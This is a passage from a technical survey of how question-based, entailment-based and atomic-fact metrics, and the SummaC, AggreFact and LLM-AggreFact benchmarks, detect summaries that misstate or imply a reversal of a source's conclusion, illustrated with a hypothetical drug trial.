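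R2 ends with "X should become standard treatment." The natural questions are "What should become standard treatment?" and "What should X become?" The manufacturer uses the same words in D3, so a model that matches phrases will answer "X" and "standard treatment" from the report. R2 would then score as highly as R1, despite its false recommendation. A more careful model might label both questions unanswerable, since the report only mentions what the manufacturer said.

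This reversal would be much easier to catch if R2 attributed the conclusion to someone. With the wording "The authors conclude that X should become standard treatment", the checker could generate the question "Who concludes this?" The answer from the summary would be "the authors", and the answer from the report would probably be "the manufacturer".

Question-and-answer pairs can express a stated reversal if someone writes the right question. In an example from Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, police investigate a company and let it continue operating, but the summary says they ordered it to stop. One of the paper's illustrative questions, about what the police did after the investigation, has the verdict as its answer, and the summary's answer, "Order to cease operations", is plainly wrong. An automatic generator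 restricted to noun phrases might not produce that question.

Merged referents are harder to catch. When D5 follows the death figures, the checker might generate the question "What had gone by one year?" The answer from both texts is "the difference", so F1 is 1, even though the phrase refers to something different in each.

### What QAFactEval improves

Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *QAFactEval*, tested each component of these checkers separately, then combined the best choices. On the validation part of the SummaC benchmark, the full metric had a balanced accuracy of 77.5%. Replacing one component at a time gave these results:

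| Change to QAFactEval | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 77.5% |
| Ask only about named entities | 66.4% |
| Use a weaker question generator | 67.0% |
| Compare answers by shared words (F1) | 71.7% |
| Stop giving zero to questions the document can't answer | 72.1% |
| Keep questions that the summary itself can't answer | 73.8% |
| Use a smaller question-answering model | 77.0% |

Choosing which phrases to ask about matters more than the quality of the question-answering model. Asking about named entities works badly, partly because a summary contains about three of them on average, whereas the other ways of choosing phrases find more than ten. The best question generator writes long questions that repeat much of the summary's wording, which makes them easier to answer correctly. QAFactEval also replaces F1 with a model trained on human judgments of whether two answers match.

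With these changes, QAFactEval scored 77.8% on the test set, compared with 68.2% for QuestEval and 74.3% for SummaC-Conv. The rule for unanswerable questions is the most relevant to R2. Fabbri and colleagues note that a phrase can appear in both texts in different contexts, so a model forced to answer may return the matching phrase and hide the error. This is how D3 hides R2's false recommendation. If the model detects that the report itself never recommends a standard treatment, QAFactEval gives the unanswerable questions a score of zero.

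None of this affects R1, whose questions all have correct answers. Combining QAFactEval with SummaC-Conv and training on labelled examples raised accuracy to 79.5%, and *TRUE* likewise found that question-based and NLI metrics complement each other. But both components score R1 as fully consistent if they work properly, so combining them doesn't help.

Fabbri and colleagues deliberately left out questions about the source because they thought these might confuse consistency with relevance. For a similar reason, they relabelled summaries with omission errors in one of the benchmark's datasets from inconsistent to consistent, since most of these summaries copied the article faithfully. This is right under the narrow definition of consistency, but it means a metric would lose points for flagging R1.

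### QuestEval's questions about the source

QuestEval, which Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021) introduced in *QuestEval*, asks questions about both texts. Its precision score resembles QAGS, with questions from the summary and answers compared by F1. For its recall score, QuestEval generates questions from the source and checks whether the summary can answer them:

Rec = Σ W(q) × (1 − u(q)) / Σ W(q).

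W(q) is the importance of question q, and u(q) is the probability that the summary contains no answer to it. QuestEval combines precision and recall into a final score with the F1 formula.

QuestEval can therefore detect that R1 omits deaths, because R1 doesn't contain the answer to "How many patients died on X?", a question about D6. But R1 contains answers about breathlessness and walking distance that F doesn't. If the report produces one question per sentence and all seven questions have equal weight, the two summaries tie at 0.6, just as they tied under Jhaveri and colleagues' reward.

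Short summaries score poorly on this measure even when they are faithful. Suppose a longer report yields 20 equally weighted questions, and a one-sentence summary gives the correct verdict but answers only four of them. Its recall is 0.2 and its final score is 0.33. A longer summary that leaves out the verdict is misleading, but it scores 0.57 because it contains more facts and answers eight questions.

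Scialom and colleagues added the weights W to deal with this. They trained a model on news articles with human-written summaries, labelling a question important if the summary answered it. The weight of a new question is the model's estimated probability that it is important.

For drug X, the weights can determine whether F or R1 scores higher. If the questions about D6 and D7 have a weight of 0.9 and the other five have 0.3, F's final score rises to 0.78 and R1's falls to 0.43. If the high weights go to D2 and D4 instead, the two scores are swapped. A model trained on news would probably weight questions about deaths heavily. It may be less reliable when a reversal depends on a technical sentence, such as one reporting that an apparent benefit was not statistically significant.

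The measured benefit of learning the weights was small. Scialom and colleagues compared versions of QuestEval with human ratings of news summaries for consistency and for relevance, which concerns how much important and unnecessary information a summary contains. These are the correlations:

| Version | Consistency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the summary only | 0.465 | 0.222 |
| Questions from the source only | 0.305 | 0.376 |
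| Both, with equal weights | 0.437 | 0.375 |
| Both, with learned weights | 0.420 | 0.392 |

Learned weights raised the correlation with relevance by 0.017 and lowered the correlation with consistency by the same amount. The model did learn something about importance, since the share of questions that were important and answered correlated with relevance at 0.376, while the share that were unimportant and answered had a slightly negative correlation. Scialom and colleagues suggest that users could design their own weights, since different readers need different information. For medical reports, someone could give the most weight to harms and recommendations.

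QuestEval's scores correlate better with consistency when they use only the summary questions, so people who want a consistency score have a good reason to drop the source questions. Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022) did this in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization* for that reason. The recommended settings for the version of QuestEval they tested also turn off the learned weights. A user who drops the source questions and turns off the weights loses the parts of QuestEval that could have separated F from R1.

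Another weakness of the recall score, which Scialom and colleagues acknowledge, is that it checks whether the summary answers a question but not whether the answer is right. A summary that swapped the two death counts would still get full recall for the question about deaths on X. Precision could catch the swap, because a question generated from the summary would have the answer 12 in the summary and 24 in the report. But QuestEval hardly responded to factual corrections in Ramprasad and Wallace's tests, so it may not catch such errors reliably.

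### Finding the wrong words

Each question corresponds to a phrase in the summary, so these checkers seem able to show a user exactly where a summary goes wrong. Kamoi and colleagues tested this on news summaries in which people had marked the incorrect words. As a baseline they used a crude word-matching rule that marks a word as wrong if it doesn't appear in the article. The table gives F1 for finding incorrect phrases, counting only phrases that both question-based metrics had checked:

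| Method | GD21 summaries | CLIFF, CNN and Daily Mail | CLIFF, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| QuestEval | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| QAFactEval | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.49 |

GD21 and CLIFF are the datasets with the marked words, and XSum is a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. Word matching did better on all three.

The main cause is that errors in the summary carry over into the questions. In an example from Kamoi and colleagues, a summary correctly mentions someone's collection of matchbox labels but invents the claim that it took 15 years. The checker generates the question "What have I been collecting for 15 years?" A good question-answering model finds no answer in the article, so the checker marks the correct phrase, "matchbox labels", as an error. The summary still rightly loses points, so metrics can score whole summaries well and still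 flag the wrong words.

The same thing can happen with R2. If the model correctly gives no answer to "What should become standard treatment?", the checker marks "X" as the error, although the actual error is presenting the manufacturer's opinion as a finding. The questions also miss some errors, because between 24% and 29% of the incorrect words in the three sets were outside names and noun phrases. About a quarter of those words were verbs, which often determine whether a sentence describes a benefit or a harm.

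Kamoi and colleagues wrote 2,186 questions by hand for 150 summaries, in short, medium and long versions, but none of the three lengths beat QAFactEval's automatic questions at finding errors. Short questions can have several correct answers in the article, while long ones are more likely to include the summary's error. Kamoi and colleagues recommend entailment-based metrics instead, partly because a question that repeats nearly a whole sentence already tests entailment indirectly.

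### Newer questions about key points

Researchers still use the older checkers; *QFS-Composer* (2026), a summarization system for languages with few resources, includes both QAGS and QuestEval in its evaluation. Newer methods often give the questions to a large language model, which can handle questions whose answers are not short phrases.

*Preserving What Matters* (2026) starts with key questions about the document and asks a model whether a reader could answer each one from the summary. If "Should doctors use X?" were one of them, F would pass and R1 should fail, because R1 makes no recommendation. But R2 would pass, because it gives a clear but wrong answer and the model receives only the questions and the summary, not the document. *Information Satisfaction* (2026) has the same limitation, though its purpose is different. It scores how well a summary answers a particular reader's query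 and tells the model to disregard fidelity.

A fixed checklist can include questions about how the summary relates to the source. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes one on whether the summary reflects the relative importance of the source's key points, which R1 does not, and another on whether it attributes claims to the right sources, which is relevant to R2. These questions cover the right faults, but the model itself has to determine which points are important.

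A checker could instead start from the main conclusion. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) does not use question answering, but its prompt extracts a report's main conclusions, including recommendations, as complete passages with their nearby qualifications. A question generator could then use D7 to produce "Should doctors use X?", and the checker could look for the answer in both the report and the summary. The answer is no in the report and in F, yes in R2, and missing from R1. Comparing the answers would expose R2's reversal. R1 would also fail to match, but so would a harmless summary that described only how the trial was run. To tell those two apart, the checker would have to predict what a reader is likely to conclude from the summary.

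## What the SummaC, AggreFact and LLM-AggreFact benchmarks test

A benchmark can show that a metric misses reversed conclusions only if its labels count them as errors and enough of its summaries contain them to affect the scores. SummaC, AggreFact and LLM-AggreFact could show this for stated reversals, like the one in R2. An implied reversal, like the one in R1, would usually be labelled "consistent", so a metric that flagged it would lose points.

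### One label per summary

The SummaC benchmark, which Laban and colleagues built alongside the metric of the same name, combines six earlier datasets. Each item is a news article, a summary written by a program, and one label, either consistent or inconsistent. The original annotators had worked in very different ways, so each dataset needed its own rule for producing that label:

| Dataset | Articles | Test summaries | Consistent | Rule for the label "consistent" |
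|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoGenSumm | CNN/DM | 400 | 49.8% | Original label |
| XSumFaith | XSum | 1,250 | 10.2% | No invented or distorted content |
| Polytope | CNN/DM | 634 | 6.6% | None of five accuracy errors |
| FactCC | CNN/DM | 503 | 85.0% | Original label |
| SummEval | CNN/DM | 850 | 90.6% | Every annotator gave 5 out of 5 for consistency |
| FRANK | Both | 1,575 | 33.2% | Most annotators found no error |

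CNN/DM stands for CNN and the Daily Mail. The summaries usually have three sentences or fewer, and those of XSum articles have only one. A one-sentence summary can still mislead through what it includes or leaves out, but not through the order of its sentences or the effect of one sentence on the meaning of another.

A summary that explicitly reverses the document's conclusion would normally get the label "inconsistent" under any of these rules. But a summary with a wrong surname gets the same label, so a metric that catches wrong names and misses reversed conclusions can still score well.

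The benchmark probably also contains summaries like R1. Seven of the 23 systems in SummEval only copy from the article, so about 260 of its 850 test summaries should be entirely copied. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, 4.9% of such summaries misled readers but had no other fault. At that rate, SummEval would contain about twelve. Annotators who rate summaries for consistency will probably rate copied sentences as fully consistent. If they do, a metric that flags all twelve loses 0.8 points of balanced accuracy on SummEval. If they had labelled the twelve inconsistent, catching them all would add about 6.5 points on SummEval and 1.1 to the average over the six datasets, enough to change a close ranking. This is a rough estimate, and only some of the twelve would fully reverse an article's conclusion.

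### How AggreFact treats omissions

Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, expanded the SummaC benchmark into AggreFact. They dropped CoGenSumm, kept the other five datasets and added four more, all with summaries of CNN/DM or XSum articles. When they removed duplicates, they found 100 summaries whose labels differed between datasets, and decided those labels themselves.

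Tang and colleagues' most important change for reversed conclusions was to Polytope, where they relabelled summaries with errors of omission, addition or duplication as consistent because they did not regard these as errors of factual consistency. Omission is one of Polytope's five accuracy errors, so under the SummaC rule a summary could be inconsistent simply because it left something out. Polytope was therefore the one part of the SummaC benchmark where R1 might have been marked inconsistent for not mentioning the deaths. The same rule could also have failed F, which omits the early benefits.

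The new labels seem to have changed which metrics did well. On the original Polytope labels, QuestEval had the highest balanced accuracy of all the metrics tested, at 70.3%, compared with 62.7% for SummaC-Conv. On the 450 test summaries by the oldest systems in AggreFact's version, QuestEval scored 68.7% and SummaC-Conv 79.1%. The comparison isn't exact, because Tang and colleagues chose separate cut-offs for older and newer systems. Still, one would expect a change in this direction, because QuestEval's questions about the source penalize omissions, which helps only if omissions count as errors.

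AggreFact still counts another of Polytope's accuracy errors, "positive-negative aspect", as an error. Tang and colleagues cite Polytope among the works that annotate negation errors, so this category should cover some reversals that a summary states explicitly.

### Older summarizers make easier errors

AggreFact groups its summaries by the generation of the program that wrote them. "Old" systems predate the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, "early Transformer" systems include BERTSum and GPT-2, and the newest group consists of BART, PEGASUS and T5. On CNN/DM articles, balanced accuracy varied with the group:

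| Metric | Old | Early Transformer | Newest |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuestEval | 65.2% | 64.3% | 63.7% |
| SummaC-ZS | 76.3% | 76.5% | 63.3% |
| SummaC-Conv | 78.9% | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| QAFactEval | 80.3% | 69.1% | 61.6% |
| ChatGPT, asked for yes or no | 74.3% | 64.5% | 66.2% |

Old systems wrote about 70% of the CNN/DM test summaries, so an overall score mainly reflects errors such as obvious repetition. QAFactEval beat QuestEval by almost ten points on the SummaC benchmark but trails it by two points on the newest summaries. The results on XSum were more mixed. Even the newest group is several years old, and Tang and colleagues recommended adding summaries by large language models.

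They also sorted errors into types. An error is intrinsic if the summary misrepresents words from the article, and extrinsic if it adds something that readers can't verify from the article. Each kind can affect a noun phrase or a predicate, meaning the main verb and the words closely tied to it. A stated reversal would usually be a predicate error. In one of their examples, a summary claims that a study recommended adding folic acid to flour, an unsupported recommendation much like R2's.

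On 60 CNN/DM summaries with only intrinsic predicate errors, SummaC-ZS flagged 71.7%, SummaC-Conv 65.0%, QAFactEval 51.7% and QuestEval 50.0%. The sample is small, and a metric can score higher by flagging more summaries of every kind. But these figures suggest that the metrics could often miss even a reversal stated in the main verb.

None of AggreFact's error types covers false connections between statements. Tang and colleagues discarded these discourse errors because they were uncommon and absent from most of the datasets. FRANK's labels include false connections, but when the team converted those labels, they classed these errors as intrinsic predicate errors. They then left FRANK out of their analysis of how well metrics detect each error type, so those results don't measure how well any metric detects false connections.

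### FRANK's link errors

*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) did give these errors their own class. Its labels cover 2,250 summaries. Three crowd workers judged each sentence in the context of the whole summary and chose from seven error types if they thought it was wrong. In a pilot, workers had agreed less when they rated whole summaries.

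A discourse link error connects statements wrongly, such as by giving a false cause or a false order of events. In one example, an article reports that scientists had to sequence the DNA of Ebola and then run successful trials, but the summary puts the trials first. For drug X, a summary would have a link error if it ended, "After the trial, the manufacturer said that X should become standard treatment."

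Coreference errors are a separate class, covering pronouns and other expressions that refer to the wrong thing. "By one year the difference had gone" contains a coreference error when it follows the death figures. FRANK's error types therefore cover two of the four routes to a reversal, reordering and merged referents, at least when the false connection is clear from the wording. R1 has neither error, so it would be labelled "consistent".

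Link errors were rare, occurring in 3% of the incorrect summaries (0% to 9% depending on the system), or a few dozen of the 2,250 summaries. BART is the only system in FRANK that belongs to AggreFact's newest group. Of its 250 summaries, 23.8% were incorrect, and 4% of those, or two or three summaries, had a link error. The numbers are low partly because almost half of FRANK consists of one-sentence XSum summaries. Coreference errors were more common, occurring in 10% of the incorrect summaries overall and 33% of BART's.

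Crowd workers also found coreference errors hard to spot. When two workers marked one and the third disagreed, the third chose "no error" in 69.7% of cases. Pagnoni and colleagues suggest that people who have read the article subconsciously connect a reference to the right person or thing, without noticing that the summary never mentions it. The same could happen with misleading selection, because an annotator who has just read about the deaths on drug X knows more than someone who reads only R1.

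To test whether metrics detect discourse errors, Pagnoni and colleagues removed these errors from the data and measured how much each metric's correlation with the human labels changed. A drop means the metric had been catching those errors. Both question-answering metrics, QAGS and FEQA, correlated negatively with discourse errors, and FactCC, a classifier trained on artificial mistakes, had almost no correlation with them. DAE, which checks whether the article entails each grammatical relation between two words of the summary, did best. But the test combined link errors with coreference errors, which were about three times as common, so DAE may have done well mainly by catching coreference errors. The test didn't include SummaC, AlignScore, QuestEval or QAFactEval.

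### Why single claims can't contain an implied reversal

LLM-AggreFact, which Tang, Laban and Durrett released in 2024 with the MiniCheck model, covers much more than news. Each item contains a claim, a document, and a label for whether the document supports the claim. According to *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026), the sources include Wikipedia claims, steps in chains of reasoning, answers to experts' questions, statements by search engines that cite their evidence, and sentences from summaries of dialogues. Partly supported claims generally count as unsupported.

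A stated reversal can appear in this format. For example, the claim "X should become standard treatment" is a good test item when paired with the trial report, and a checker is wrong if it accepts D3 as support for the claim.

An implied reversal disappears when a summary becomes a set of claims. Splitting F and R1 gives six items:

- D1, D6 and D7 from F
- D1, D2 and D4 from R1

The report supports all of them. The same six items could also come from two different summaries, one with D1, D2 and D7 and the other with D1, D4 and D6. The first reports an early benefit and the advice against using X, while the second reports the longer walking distance and the deaths. Neither suggests that X is worth taking. Because the items are identical either way, a checker given only the items cannot determine whether one of the original summaries was misleading.

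D4 might also mislead someone if it were the entire summary. As a test item, however, it is judged only on whether the report supports the statement that walking distance rose by 30 metres at one month, and the report does support it.

Some items in LLM-AggreFact have more than one sentence. Zhang, Feng and Zhou found 1,017 of them in the part from CNN/DM, with an average of 3.3 sentences, and 644 in the other parts, with an average of 2.1. The CNN/DM part could therefore include summaries like R1, but it offers little opportunity to test links. It has 250 FRANK summaries, the same as the number of BART summaries in AggreFact's newest group. If they are the same summaries, only two or three have a link error.

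A high score on LLM-AggreFact is good evidence that a checker can tell whether a document supports a short statement, in more kinds of text than the older benchmarks cover. A checker needs this skill to reject R2's recommendation, but a high score isn't evidence that it would notice anything wrong with R1.

### Do annotators overlook one bad sentence?

Most of these benchmarks assume that one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary inconsistent. Zhang, Feng and Zhou tested whether the human labels follow this rule. They suspected that annotators often accept a summary when most of it is right, a tendency they call averaging bias.

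Five language models judged each sentence of every summary separately as supported (1) or unsupported (0). The verdicts for each summary were then combined in two ways, by taking the minimum and by taking the mean. For verdicts of 1, 1 and 0, the minimum is 0 and the mean is 0.67. The minimum follows the strict rule that one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unsupported. If annotators apply that rule and the models judge sentences accurately, the minimum should correlate better with the human labels than the mean does.

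They used the multi-sentence items in LLM-AggreFact, split into CNN/DM and other sources, and two more benchmarks. DiverSumm contains 563 longer summaries, including summaries of scientific papers, government reports and meetings. HaluEval contains 20,000 news summaries, half of them deliberately false. Each cell gives the correlation for the minimum, then for the mean:

| Judge | LLM-AggreFact, CNN/DM | LLM-AggreFact, other | DiverSumm | HaluEval |
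|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.07 / 0.18 | 0.46 / 0.41 | 0.26 / 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.27 / 0.27 | 0.11 / 0.21 | 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.31 / 0.40 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.39 / 0.41 | 0.19 / 0.24 | 0.40 / 0.41 | 0.39 / 0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.25 / 0.23 | 0.14 / 0.17 | 0.33 / 0.28 | 0.31 / 0.40 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.20 / 0.21 | 0.15 / 0.18 | 0.15 / 0.29 | 0.14 / 0.26 |

The mean did better for all five judges on HaluEval and the other sources, and for three of the five on CNN/DM and DiverSumm. Small gaps don't rule out a strong bias. In a simulation of the CNN/DM summaries with a perfect judge, the mean led by only 0.03 when 60% of the labels came from averaging.

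Errors by the judges could also make the mean look better, even if annotators were strict, because one false alarm reduces the minimum to 0 but lowers the mean only slightly. To check this, Zhang, Feng and Zhou labelled the sentences of 25 summaries per benchmark by hand, and found that the judges were wrong on 10% to 29% of them. They calculated that the comparison is reliable up to an error rate of 17.5% on CNN/DM and 32.2% on the other sources, and at any error rate below 50% on DiverSumm and HaluEval. Their estimated error rates are all within these limits. They write that the confidence intervals are too, but in their table the intervals for all five judges on CNN/DM extend to between 22% and 26%, above the 17.5% limit, and three of the five intervals for the other sources also cross their limit.

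They also looked for specific mistakes in the labels. They picked out summaries with the label "consistent" in which all five judges had flagged at least one sentence, and checked a sample of the flagged sentences themselves:

| Benchmark | Consistent summaries flagged by all five judges | Flagged sentences confirmed as unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-AggreFact, CNN/DM | 2% | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| LLM-AggreFact, other | 40% | 22 of 28 (79%) |
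| DiverSumm | 7% | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| HaluEval | 14% | 24 of 27 (89%) |

Some of the confirmed errors matter, such as a summary that puts Barcelona six points clear when the article reported that the manager was six games from winning the title. Others are text left over from web pages, like an invitation to click for more news.

The 40% figure should be treated with caution because these items are often not proper summaries. In the 25 that Zhang, Feng and Zhou labelled sentence by sentence, 54% of the units were unclear or fragments. HaluEval's problem is different because its "consistent" summaries are reference summaries that its creators assumed to be accurate, so any errors in those labels can't come from averaging annotators' judgments.

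Even on CNN/DM, 618 of the 1,017 summaries come from CLIFF, FRANK and Polytope, where annotators marked errors in particular words or sentences and a rule then set the overall label. If such a summary is wrongly labelled consistent, the annotators probably missed the error rather than forgave it. The study is therefore better evidence that summaries labelled consistent can contain local errors than that annotators forgive those errors when judging a summary as a whole.

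The same pattern appeared within sentences. Zhang, Feng and Zhou split sentences from two datasets, TofuEval and MSumBench, into about five short claims each, and the mean claim score again correlated better with the human labels than the minimum did, for every judge. All five judges found an unsupported claim in 13.9% of the sentences labelled consistent in TofuEval and 9.8% of those in MSumBench, but manual checks of 20 cases confirmed only 9. False alarms like these hurt the minimum more because one wrongly low score is enough to set it.

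Two of the nine confirmed errors, both in sentences that annotators had accepted, resemble the reversals in R2. In one, the source described a further attempt to restore weapons inspections before any military action, but the sentence said that the United States might act whatever the outcome of the talks. In the other, the source contained a recommendation to approve terms for a housing site, but the sentence said that the city would provide the land.

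### What these labels reward

If annotators forgive or miss local errors, a metric that agrees with their labels isn't necessarily a strict checker. Suppose they label R2 consistent because three of its four sentences are right. A metric that uses the lowest sentence score rejects R2, which the benchmark counts as a mistake. A metric that averages the sentence scores gives R2 0.73 and accepts it if the cut-off is 0.7, which the benchmark counts as correct. This may partly explain why the mean beat the minimum in Laban and colleagues' tests, although false alarms by the NLI model would have the same effect.

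How often annotators would accept R2 is unknown. The study counts errors without weighing their importance, and a false recommendation may be easier to notice than a wrong number. The study also covers only local errors, so it doesn't show how annotators treat implied reversals like R1, which has no unsupported sentence to overlook.

Labelling every sentence and applying the strict rule would make the labels more reliable for R2, but R1 would always count as consistent. Annotators who judge the summary as a whole can at least object to R1. A benchmark for both kinds of reversal would need a label for each sentence and a separate label for the conclusion that the whole summary suggests. The label for the conclusion would preferably come from people who haven't yet read the source.

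## D-FActScore and MontageLie: true statements that make a false text

FActScore set the pattern for checking long texts written by language models by dividing a text into atomic facts and reporting the share that a source supports. Because these facts are smaller than the sentences SummaC and AlignScore use, FActScore is better at finding a false detail inside a sentence, but it discards most of what connects one statement to the next. Two groups of researchers have since studied texts in which every statement is true but the whole is false. One group studied texts that combine facts about different people with the same name, and the other studied texts that present events in the wrong order.

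### How FActScore counts facts

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, use two steps. A language model splits the text into atomic facts, and then a person or another model checks each fact against a chosen knowledge source. For a text y with a set of atomic facts A and a source C, the score is

f(y) = (1/|A|) × Σ_{a in A} [1 if C supports a, otherwise 0].

A language model's FActScore is the average of f over the prompts it answers. Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and had annotators check the facts against Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. Min and colleagues also built an automatic scorer that came within 2 points of the human scores, and used it on 6,500 biographies.

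FActScore checks atomic facts rather than whole sentences because a sentence often mixes truth and error, and a single label for such a sentence is either too harsh or too vague. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 atomic facts on average, and 40% of the sentences had both supported and unsupported facts.

Checking small units can also expose a reversal that the text states directly. *CREDENCE* (2026), a method for splitting claims before checking them, gives the example of two scientific claims that differ in one word. Both say that a gene variant has two effects on nerve cells, but one adds that the variant delays the cells' degeneration and the other that the variant causes it. The checker accepted both claims when they were whole. After they were split, it still accepted the shared parts but rejected one of the two opposite endings. Min and colleagues found a similar error in a biography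 that listed *Zero* among an actor's successful films, although Wikipedia describes the film as a commercial failure.

The drawback is that splitting the true sentences makes a false conclusion count for less. R1, the selective summary of the drug X trial, contains about five atomic facts:

- The trial compared X with placebo.
- It had 400 patients.
- The patients had heart failure.
- Patients on X were less breathless in the first month.
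- Walking distance rose by 30 metres at one month.

All five are true, so R1 scores 1. R2 adds the false recommendation and scores 5/6, or 0.83. Judging each of its four sentences correctly and averaging the results would give 0.75. The average ChatGPT biography in Min and colleagues' data had about 35 facts. A text with 35 facts whose only error was a reversed conclusion would score 97%.

Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind their formula: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, every fact is equally important, and the pieces of information in the source don't conflict or overlap. Biographies checked against Wikipedia fit these assumptions reasonably well, but a trial report fits them badly because the deaths on X matter more than the walking distance, and the report contains both the manufacturer's recommendation and the authors' rejection of it. Min and colleagues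 also warn that FActScore measures precision, not recall, so a model can raise its score by writing fewer facts.

Their annotation did allow for one kind of dependence between facts. Annotators could mark a fact as irrelevant, and some facts got this label because they depended on an earlier unsupported statement. But no label covered a fact that is true and relevant, yet misleads because of the facts around it.

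### Two men called Dick Hanley

Wikipedia has articles on two men called Dick Hanley. One was a swimmer born in 1936, and the other worked in American football and died in 1970. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) prompted Llama-13b-chat for a biography of Dick Hanley, and the model combined the two into one man who was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Every fact in the biography has support in one of the two articles, so its FActScore is 100% even though no such man existed.

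Chiang and Lee's metric, D-FActScore, adds a step before verification:

1. Split the paragraph into atomic facts.
2. Put two facts in the same group if a reader with no prior knowledge might think they concern the same individual.
3. For each group, find the person in the knowledge source who matches it best.
4. Check every fact in the group against that person's article only.
5. Report the share of all facts that pass.

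If A_i is the i-th group of facts and C_i is the article linked to it, the score is

D-FS(y) = (1/|A|) × Σ_i Σ_{a in A_i} [1 if C_i supports a, otherwise 0].

Suppose a merged biography has ten facts, six found only in the swimmer's article and four only in the other man's. FActScore gives the biography a score of 1. D-FActScore puts all ten facts in one group, links the group to the swimmer, and gives a score of 0.6 because only six of the facts are in the swimmer's article.

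To measure how often models merge people, Chiang and Lee collected 500 ambiguous names from Wikipedia, each shared by 4.6 people on average. The models received five retrieved passages per name, often about different people, and had to write a biography from them. Annotators then scored 100 paragraphs from each of three models:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Gap in points | Biographies a reader would count | People actually described |
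|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 6.2 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 91.9 | 83.2 | 8.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 | 16.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

The last two columns show the reason for the gaps. ChatGPT usually described two people and made clear that there were two, while Llama's paragraphs almost always read like one biography, even when they described more than one person.

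The two metrics also rank the models differently. Llama beats Tulu by 2.9 points on FActScore but loses to it by 4.8 on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee read the paragraphs and found that Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, which raises its FActScore. Tulu was better at keeping facts about different people separate. Someone choosing by FActScore would therefore have picked the more misleading model.

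The abstract reports a gap of over 10% for four open models, but in the human evaluation only Llama's gap exceeds 10 points. Chiang and Lee also ran an automatic version of D-FActScore on all 500 names, and in its default setting the four open models had gaps of 2.3 to 8.6 points. That version tends to be lenient, giving D-FActScores 4 to 8 points higher than people gave the same paragraphs. All these figures come from names chosen because they are ambiguous, so ordinary biographies would show smaller gaps.

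D-FActScore is unusual because its second step depends on what a reader would believe after reading the whole paragraph. Such judgments can be unreliable. Zhang and colleagues' annotators often disagreed about which summaries were misleading, but Chiang and Lee's annotators largely agreed on how many biographies a paragraph contained, and GPT-3.5's average count was within 0.1 of theirs for every model. This is probably because "How many people does this text seem to describe?" is a much narrower question than "Is this text misleading?" A question such as "Does this text suggest that doctors should use X?" might work equally well, though nobody in these studies tried it.

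Merging can also reverse a medical conclusion. A review might cover two trials of X. In one, heart-failure patients breathed more easily at first but died more often. In the other, the participants were healthy volunteers, and none died. A summary might read, "Patients on X were less breathless. There were no deaths." Each sentence is supported by one of the trials, so FActScore gives the summary 1. Regrouping by trial would give 0.5, because a reader would take both sentences to describe the same trial, and neither trial supports both. This works only if a program can divide the source by trial. Chiang and Lee note that text about people similarly requires sources that can be divided by person, and they expect this to be difficult with ordinary web pages that give too little information to tell two people apart.

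D-FActScore doesn't help with the single trial of X. All the facts in R1 are about that trial, so they form one group with the whole report as their source, and R1 still scores 1. D-FActScore also misses the error in "By one year the difference had gone", where "the difference" refers to the wrong thing because the sentence follows the death figures. Chiang and Lee distinguish this kind of error, which can also occur with a pronoun such as "he", from the problem they address, in which two people share a name.

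### When is it safe to split a text?

Chiang and Lee acknowledge that true facts can also form a false text in ways that don't involve names. Their other example uses "because" to falsely link two true facts, one about Mount Fuji's rank among Japan's mountains and the other about the size of Tokyo's population. They leave this kind of error to future work.

The example shows what a claim-level metric assumes. Let T be the text and a₁ to aₙ its atomic facts. Rejecting T because one fact is false requires only that T entails each fact, which a careful splitter can usually ensure. Accepting T because all its facts are true requires the opposite direction,

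a₁ and a₂ and … and aₙ together entail T,

and this fails for the Fuji sentence because no atomic fact contains the "because". An unsupported fact is therefore good evidence against a text, but a perfect score is much weaker evidence in its favour.

It seems that nobody has worked out when the second direction holds. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 works, up to the end of August 2026, on applying formal methods such as logic and automated proof to fact-checking. They found no criterion for when splitting a claim into atoms preserves its truth, and they list this as an open problem. They searched by following citations rather than screening every publication, and warn that such a criterion may exist outside their collection. They propose stating the property in natural logic, which reasons about sentences without translating them into formulas, and then testing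 existing splitters against it.

A simple fix for part of the problem is to treat each link between facts as a fact of its own. The splitter would then add "Tokyo has about 14 million people because Fuji is Japan's highest mountain" to the list, and a good checker would reject it. The same approach would catch "After the trial, the manufacturer said that X should become standard treatment." But if a summary puts the manufacturer's opinion after the results with no linking word, the splitter has no link to extract.

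R1 is different because its five facts together entail everything it literally states, so the split would meet even a perfect criterion for preserving truth. Kekatos and colleagues discuss a similar objection, that a claim can be logically sound and still mislead because readers infer more than its premises support. They accept this as a limit on formal methods, and add that a split that preserves truth may still lose what the original text suggests.

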